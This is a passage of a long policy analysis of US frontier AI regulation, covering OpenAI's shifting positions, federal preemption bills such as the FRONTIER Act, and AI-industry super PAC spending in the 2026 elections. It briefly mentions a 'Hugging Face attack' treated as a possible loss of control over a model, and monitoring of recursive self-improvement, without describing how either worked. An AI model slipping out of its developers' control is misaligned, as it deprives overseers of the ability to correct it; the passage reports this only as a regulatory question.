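OpenAI says it changed its mind. Lehane wrote that the company was now supporting some bills it had not endorsed before, after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Some of its conduct supports this. OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, its next major model, until it had stronger security, and it said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that is accurate, it was already bearing the burden of measures it wanted the law to require. By September it also reported that it had expanded its monitoring of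 models during training and evaluation. All of this evidence comes from the company.

A change of view about capabilities does not explain everything. OpenAI's main objection in 2024 and 2025 was to a patchwork of state laws, and more capable models do not remove that problem. Its answer is what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar protections that Congress later turns into a national standard. This suggests a fourth explanation, that OpenAI wanted uniform rules all along and changed its method when Congress failed to provide them. Calvin, who welcomed the August request, wrote that reverse federalism seemed "kinda like normal federalism to me". He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53.

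OpenAI has also faced the charge of regulatory capture. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Fortune that stricter monitoring could create a "moat" against newer firms. He thought the rules might both protect OpenAI and be necessary. OpenAI had warned about the cost of compliance for startups in August 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. The worry is limited for now, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI still wanted startups exempt in September 2026. The worry would grow if legislators lowered that threshold.

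Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian, "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

OpenAI's later conduct could help distinguish between these explanations. A company that has changed its mind should ask for the SB 53 amendment again in a new session, when there is time to pass it and the hack is no longer news. It should also support bills before the decisive vote and accept rules that cost it more than its rivals. A company that mainly wants uniformity will resist a state that goes further than its neighbours, even if the stricter rule is better. A company that is responding to pressure will lose interest when the pressure eases. In September 2026 Lehane listed independent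 audits in a Massachusetts bill among the measures OpenAI supported. Legislators were still considering that bill, so OpenAI could lobby for the audits or let them be dropped.

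## The push for federal law to override state AI laws

Congress could override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with a single statute. OpenAI and several trade groups have opposed state bills on the ground that the federal government should regulate instead. The strength of that argument depends on the federal rule proposed, so the most important part of each proposal is what it would require of labs once their state duties ended.

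### The proposals of 2025

In March 2025 the White House was collecting public comments for a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission proposed a voluntary partnership that would give companies relief from state AI bills if they cooperated with the federal government. Google's asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models in favour of a national framework centred on security. Anthropic's focused on building the government's capacity to test models for national security risks and did not ask for preemption.

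OpenAI's proposal would have given labs legally secure relief from state law in exchange for optional cooperation, so a lab could have ended up with no enforceable duty under state or federal law. Five months later, Lehane's letter to Newsom offered California much the same trade, asking the state to count an agreement with a federal agency as compliance.

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 offered even less, since it put no federal safety duty on developers. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. The moratorium would have given Congress less reason to hurry with a national law, because it would have removed the patchwork of state laws that makes companies want one, though supporters could argue that a pause would give Congress time to write it.

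A compromise that might have saved the moratorium broke down over children's safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated exemptions for some state laws with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, attributes her reversal to a letter from 130 organisations. The organisations pointed out that the text exempted state laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so it could still block child-safety laws. Cruz would not remove the phrase, and Blackburn withdrew her support. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about laws like SB 53, because many could support a national AI standard and still reject this version.

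### Pressure from the White House

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal fund for extending broadband.

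A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order instead relied on threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of money. It placed no safety duty on the labs, so a state that gave in and repealed its frontier law would have left them with no such duty.

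On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it light on protection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted one national standard, and its head, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

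The administration also opposed a state bill that resembled SB 53. Utah's HB 286, written by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans for their frontier models and report incidents within 15 days. It also gave whistleblowers a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. No federal law imposed these duties at the time, so the administration was opposing state rules with no federal ones in place, whatever it hoped Congress would do later. The letter shows the White House's position and is not evidence about any lab.

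In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. The administration did create one new federal process for frontier models, but the government reviews set up by its June order were voluntary.

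### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released on 4 June 2026, was the first of these proposals to pair an override with substantial federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that preempted state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed. She wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists uniformity among the reasons the two gave for the bill.

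According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks that also covered the models they used internally. Violations would have carried liability of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce these standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft included incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations.

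In exchange, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could not, for example, have required companies to test a model before releasing it (Insurance Journal, 2026). They could still have regulated how people use AI, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the draft also preserved generally applicable state laws and common-law remedies. A person harmed by a carelessly tested model could therefore still have sued for negligence. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported that spring would have made such suits much harder.

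The draft's freeze would have blocked more state law than its federal duties replaced. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but simply preempt two other California provisions, one on watermarks for AI-generated content and one requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. xAI had sued to overturn the training-data law, so the draft would have given the company what it was seeking in court.

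AI safety groups objected to the freeze. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the freeze in writing and warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

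The lawmakers' fear is plausible because the line between developing a model and using one is hard to draw. If a state forbade chatbots from encouraging self-harm, it would call that a rule about use, but a company could argue that it can comply only by training the model differently, and ask a court to strike the rule down.

Industry groups were divided over the draft, although it contained the override that many of them wanted. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. TechNet, a network of technology executives that had opposed SB 53, called the draft a constructive starting point. Industry groups that wanted only uniformity had good reason to support the draft, so those that opposed it probably disliked the duties it imposed or the way it was written.

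### The federal duties in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the parts of the draft on frontier models and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the House referred to committee on 23 July 2026. The legislative database LegiScan lists three sponsors from each party (*US HB9925*, 2026).

The bill uses SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. In other respects it is stricter than the state law it would displace. The table compares SB 53 with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

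| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of the safety framework | The developer sets its own standards on topics that the law lists | The same, but it must also meet minimum requirements from the Commerce Department |
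| Outside checks | None required | A yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed body for the very largest developers |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable in itself |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a model | None | The commerce secretary may suspend it if catastrophic risk is imminent |
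| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on serious risks | None |

The fourth row matters because SB 53's reporting rules reportedly did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Under the federal text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control even though nobody was hurt, though the bill does not define "loss of control."

The most unusual part of the bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring risk and ordering corrections. The department would revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation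 had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An assessor would therefore risk its business by being lenient, a deterrent SB 53 cannot provide when a developer judges its own tests.

The standard these assessors would apply is looser than it first appears, because a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. The definition does not specify whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against profits, so much would depend on the assessors and on the official who wrote their rules.

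If an assessor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and an executive who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This suspension power is the closest any of these proposals comes to the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023, although a lab would not need permission before releasing a model.

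The same section would also protect the labs by making such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI had complained that the government was relying on questionable legal powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company concerned. A lab could reasonably accept strict rules in exchange for that predictability, so its support for the bill need not be altruistic.

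Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included protections for them. The omission is serious because the system relies on developers to report their own incidents.

Overall, the bill was still received more warmly than any earlier federal proposal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode had sponsored SB 53, thought it was meaningfully better than the June draft. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that quotes nine organisations praising the bill. None of the nine was a frontier lab or a major technology trade group. A politician's press release collects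 only praise, so the labs' absence shows that they didn't supply a quotation but doesn't show that they opposed the bill.

### What Section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) forbids any state to "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the provision's targets. States could argue that a duty already in state law is not "new", but that would contradict the sponsors' stated intention.

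The June draft's freeze would have ended after three years. Section 9(b) has no end date, but it is much narrower. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect minors. This could allow cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack to continue, since that suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. State whistleblower protections might also survive, because the section concerns what developers must disclose, not what their employees may disclose. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, supported the bill, and Trahan's office credited the group with helping to improve the text.

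The main flaw in Section 9(b) is that it would take effect immediately, while large developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, California would have lost the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty that day, but the federal duty might not have applied until 1 January 2028. For up to a year, a lab that abandoned its framework might not have broken any law on frontier safety. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready. That change would be easy to make, and any lab that says it wants a federal rule to replace state ones should have no objection to it.

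Another, smaller gap is that the federal audit duty applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, while Section 9(b) would stop states from requiring audits of anyone else. A frontier model from a developer that spent less might therefore go unaudited, and Illinois could not require an audit.

The bill also lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense as computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies start to train large models. But better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, which would justify lower thresholds. States could normally respond by passing their own laws, but Section 9(b) would prevent this.

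### The case for a single standard

The strongest reason for federal rules on catastrophic risk is that the risk crosses state lines. A model released in California is available in Ohio, and a pathogen designed with its help could spread to both. If Ohio has no frontier law, its residents depend on a California legislature they cannot vote for. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons that no state can match. Fiefia, a leading defender of state AI laws, agrees with part of this. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that at a panel in Washington on 1 December he wanted the federal government to address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

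At the same event, Schruers emphasised compliance costs and conflicting requirements. States might define AI products differently, leaving developers unsure which laws applied to them. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Large companies can hire lawyers to sort this out, but smaller ones might withdraw from a state. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," said Schruers, who wanted a harmonised national approach.

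His argument is good for AI law in general but weaker for the frontier laws that Section 9(b) targets. Small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share a common core, and SB 53 lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. The FRONTIER Act would not resolve the conflict over age verification, because it expressly preserves state laws on the subject.

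CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption less than CCIA assumes, or if clear rules make cautious customers more willing to use AI, most of the saving disappears. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, most of which have nothing to do with how labs handle catastrophic risk. The estimate therefore cannot show how much overriding SB 53 alone would save.

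Defending the states, Fiefia argued that they had acted because Congress had not, and that their laws give Congress tested examples to copy. He said of the proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler accepted that a federal law could provide consistency, but thought Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He argued that if the federal law were strong enough, courts could resolve direct contradictions between it and state laws under ordinary legal principles, and Congress would not need to bar states from regulating AI.

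This part of the states' case has held up well so far. The FRONTIER Act borrowed its main definitions and much of its structure from state law, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, sponsored it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Without such a law, a lab that asks a state to wait for Congress is asking to oversee itself for an unknown period.

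### How the labs' positions changed in 2026

OpenAI's policy agenda of 3 June 2026 departed from its March 2025 proposal by putting a comprehensive federal framework ahead of any relief from state laws. It also limited preemption to state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI wanted the framework to build on the state laws, which it praised for their "enforceable accountability". It also wanted the framework to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation create a system of independent assessment and monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

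OpenAI asked Congress to require the centre to evaluate the most capable models. This is less demanding than it sounds, because it places the duty on the agency. A lab would have a matching duty only if the law also made it hand over its models and penalised it for refusing. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety regulation. That is close to what Altman asked for in 2023 and very different from the company's March 2025 proposal. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack seven weeks earlier, so the public pressure that may explain its request to strengthen SB 53 may also partly explain this call.

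Three weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the much weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. According to the Associated Press, Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so it neither overrides state laws nor allows officials to penalise companies that ignore it.

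A company that wants binding rules can still sign the accord while it waits for a law. But opponents of regulation may use the accord as a reason not to legislate, as the California Chamber of Commerce used the 2023 commitments. The accord also makes the labs easier to judge, because all five frontier labs have now promised an outside audit. If one of them opposes the audit duty in the FRONTIER Act, it will be opposing a legal requirement to do what it has already promised.

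Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium, but it has never defended state regulation as an end in itself. It wants a federal standard and accepts that one could displace state laws on the same subject, but only if it is rigorous. That condition is why its leaked draft bill caused such a dispute. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill, but Congress will learn more from the revised text than from the promise.

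Google's and Meta's positions are less clear. Both belong to CCIA, an association that wrote to Connecticut's governor in May 2026 asking him to veto a broad AI law because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway. Neither that letter nor the companies' signatures on a voluntary accord show whether either company would accept the FRONTIER Act's audits. xAI has supported a strict state bill but challenged two milder state laws in court, so its record does not show a consistent preference for state or federal regulation.

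### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline that would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, so she needed a Republican partner less than he had once needed a Democratic one. But she will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January.

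A floor would remove most of the objections to Section 9(b). Illinois could keep its audits, and a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Washington. But a floor also brings back some of the patchwork, because each state could set its own stricter rule above the federal minimum. It also isn't always clear which of two laws is stricter. Suppose federal law requires a report of every loss of control within 15 days, and a state requires one within 72 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state law sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as more protective. Congress could avoid some of this litigation by telling courts to compare individual duties instead of whole statutes.

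Rejecting the floor is weak evidence that a lab wants weak rules, because a lab that sincerely wants one strong national standard might reject it too. The lab's position on the FRONTIER Act's duties with the original Section 9(b) attached can separate the two motives. A lab that wants uniformity should support that version, perhaps after asking for the timing to be fixed, while one that wants to avoid oversight will find reasons to oppose both.

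The method of the earlier worked example, again with illustrative figures, shows how much the second answer matters. Suppose a trustworthy lab would reject the floor with probability 0.5 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.8. Rejection alone lowers a reader's trust from 50% to about 38%. Now suppose the probability of rejecting the floor but supporting the strong national version is 0.4 for a trustworthy lab and 0.2 for an untrustworthy one. A lab that does this has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour, and trust rises from 50% to about 67%. The probability of rejecting both is then 0.1 for a trustworthy lab and 0.6 for an untrustworthy one, so trust in a lab that does so falls to about 14%.

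The labs' statements only partly answer these questions. OpenAI's June agenda makes no exception for state laws stricter than the federal one, so it supports more preemption than a floor would allow. But the agenda predates Trahan's outline, and by the end of November she had not released the full text. CCIA's public position was also unclear. Broadband Breakfast's questions to watch at the 1 December panel included whether the association would accept a floor and what it would trade for preemption.

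OpenAI will find one part of the rewritten bill especially hard to oppose. In June it asked the federal government to prioritize monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Trahan's version would require labs to disclose such work and submit to audits of it. If OpenAI resists these duties, it will need to explain how else the government could monitor work that happens inside the labs.

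## Election money from AI executives, investors and companies

Money from the AI industry helped elect some members of the Congress that will consider Trahan's rewritten bill in January. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other throughout the 2026 campaign. Investors and OpenAI's president paid for most of one, Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit behind the other, Public First. Meta funded its own super PACs for state races, and a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, formed in June to oppose Leading the Future.

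Unlike lobbyists, super PACs must declare whether they support or oppose each candidate they spend money on, so outsiders can see which candidates their donors helped or attacked.

### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a claimed fund of $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a press release, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, "and those who support that agenda" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). It therefore planned from the start to campaign against individual politicians as well as bills.

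Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, spending it against candidates who oppose the rules the donors want, and supporting allies and possible allies in both parties.

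Leading the Future passes most of its campaign money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Another super PAC, Building the Future, began running advertisements in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the nonprofit ran social media advertisements calling on Congress to set a national AI standard instead of leaving the matter to the states.

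Meta spent its own money on state elections. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reported on 23 September that Meta's American Technology Excellence Project would support state candidates from both parties and resist AI bills the company considered onerous. In a statement to CIO Dive, Meta pointed to the more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced that year. Newsom signed SB 53 six days after the launch, and Meta then welcomed it, so the company may have objected mainly to other state bills. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into two super PACs, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

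Most of that money went unspent for months. In June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of the industry's political spending, listed both committees as dormant, while two smaller Meta committees had spent $1.9 million in Texas and Illinois. Unspent money can still influence state legislators, who know it could pay for advertisements against them. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Google was also backing another super PAC, alongside Meta.

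Like its rival, Public First has a Democratic arm and a Republican arm. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs the Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Much of their money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the nonprofit, it listed the policies the group would support: transparency rules for frontier labs, limits on exports of AI chips, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

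Some Anthropic employees, including Dario Amodei, also gave directly to the super PACs. The company also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives limited amounts to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees fund it with voluntary donations of up to $5,000 each a year.

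Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates supported by the AI industry, launched on 18 June 2026 with money from tech workers and labour unions, according to *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics* (Miller, 2026).

The table relies mainly on two trackers that compile Federal Election Commission data. One is Tech Influence Watch, which the writer Molly White runs through her newsletter, Citation Needed. Its pages include *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The other is from Transformer, and its relevant pages are *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

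| Network | Largest disclosed donors | Money received | Stated aim | Reported spending on races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | About $76 million | One national AI framework, without rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" | $37.3 million in 50 federal races |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million; five other Anthropic employees, $2.2 million together | More than $80 million by the end of June, by its own count | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them | $26.4 million in federal races |
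| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | Elect state candidates who support the technology industry | $1.9 million by June 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and labour unions | $5 million at its launch | Counter Leading the Future | At least $1.5 million |

### Why the published totals differ

For the two large networks, the last column counts independent expenditures, the money that super PACs spend to support or oppose a named candidate. By that measure, Leading the Future spent about $11 million more than Public First. But in Bloomberg's count after the election, carried by NDTV Profit, Public First spent more, with over $63 million compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

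Leading the Future received about $76 million and finished with just over $20 million, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). It must therefore have spent about $55 million, which is close to Bloomberg's figure. Roughly $17 million of that does not appear as spending on federal candidates. Part of it went to state politics, including more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship. The rest presumably covered staff, consultants and issue advertising.

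The network announced much larger sums. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Yet the network's first filing, described in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), showed $50.8 million for all of 2025. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, which does not report its donors. Some was probably never paid, since Bloomberg described the $140 million as committed, and the Brockmans dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. The announcements may still have helped the network, because legislators deciding whether to sponsor a bill hear the announced sum first.

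Public First's $63 million figure comes from the group itself, and its two party arms reported only $26.4 million in independent expenditures. Part of the other $37 million went through different committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a $3 million transfer to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. The public has no itemised account of the rest.

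Tech Influence Watch's $79 million total covers 68 House and Senate seats and every AI committee it tracks. It excludes state races, and therefore most of Meta's spending. The two large networks account for about $64 million of the total. The rest presumably comes from Guardrails Alliance and groups such as Innovation Council Action, a newer one that *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists among those seeking a single national framework.

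Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives a much lower figure for pro-AI groups, just over $29 million. That is close to the $29.1 million that Leading the Future spent supporting candidates ($18.8 million for Republicans and $10.3 million for Democrats), and it seems to omit the $8.2 million the network spent against one Democrat, Alex Bores.

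### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the state's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary in June 2026 effectively chose its next representative.

By 14 February, Think Big had already spent about $1.2 million on the race, including $124,722 for two purchases of digital advertising that it reported that day in FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Governor Hochul had signed the weakened RAISE Act in December, so the advertisements could no longer change that law, but they could keep its author out of Congress and warn other legislators.

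By the end, Think Big had spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $15 million for him. Tech Influence Watch had counted $13.2 million of the pro-Bores spending by October, while Transformer's tracker listed $15.03 million in December. Late reports, amended reports or duplicate entries may explain the difference. In Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*, the same digital purchase of $294,142 appears six times in three days, and some of those entries may be duplicates.

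According to the same list, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported more than $3.5 million in television, online, newspaper and billboard advertising in the last days of the race, from 15 to 18 June. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 on the day it launched. Think Big reported only one purchase in the race over those four days, $70,738 for mailed leaflets.

Filings record an advertisement's price, medium and target, but not what it argues. In other races the advertisements were often not about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs, including some from both networks, had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, using generic names and advertisements that did not mention the technology. Voters may not have known that the donors cared about AI regulation, which matters if the results are read as a verdict on it. Readers can watch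 the advertisements in the Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), a library compiled by a critic.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Bloomberg called Bores's defeat possibly Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the technology industry's money had "buried" him. That is hard to accept, because his supporters outspent Think Big by nearly two to one. Without polling from before the advertisements, nobody can tell how many votes either side's money moved. The RAISE Act's author lost, as the network wanted, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

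The attack also had downsides for Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at industry spending against candidates who favoured regulation. If they are right, an $8 million campaign helped its opponents raise more than twice that amount. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

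### Payments through two Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Super PACs must disclose whom they pay. According to the group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the two sent their payments through shell companies set up to hide how they spent the money.

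*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that each committee had directed more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million between them so far that year, to two corporations registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025. Both corporations gave mail centres as their official locations and had no public presence.

Think Big's own filings are consistent with part of this account. Its February report on the Bores race lists one payee for both purchases, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, at a numbered unit in Sparks, Nevada. Lantern appears to be one of the two companies. The report shows that Lantern received $113,611 for "Digital Advertising / Production", but not who made the advertisements or which websites ran them. FEC records of 22 July show Think Big still paying Lantern, this time for a House race in Washington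 state, so the complaint had not ended the arrangement.

The complaint is an allegation, and the committees could argue that the companies acted as consultants. Campaigns routinely buy advertising through a consultant, who pays the television stations and websites, and they report the consultant as the payee. The commission would have to decide whether these companies did a consultant's work or only passed the money on.

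Even if true, the allegation concerns only who received the money. The network's main donors are on record. It would count against the people running the committees, who would have evaded a disclosure rule while promising to work for a "strong, responsible" national framework for AI. It would count much less against Andreessen, Horowitz or the Brockmans, unless they knew how the committees paid their suppliers.

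### How far Anthropic's condition binds

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the company's first gift as support for a group backing congressional candidates. The misunderstanding was natural, because Anthropic's February announcement mentioned no restriction. It complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to AI safeguards and presented Public First Action as a way to fill the gap. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the money was restricted. By July, when it gave another $20 million, Anthropic (2026) was itself stating that neither gift could be used "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office".

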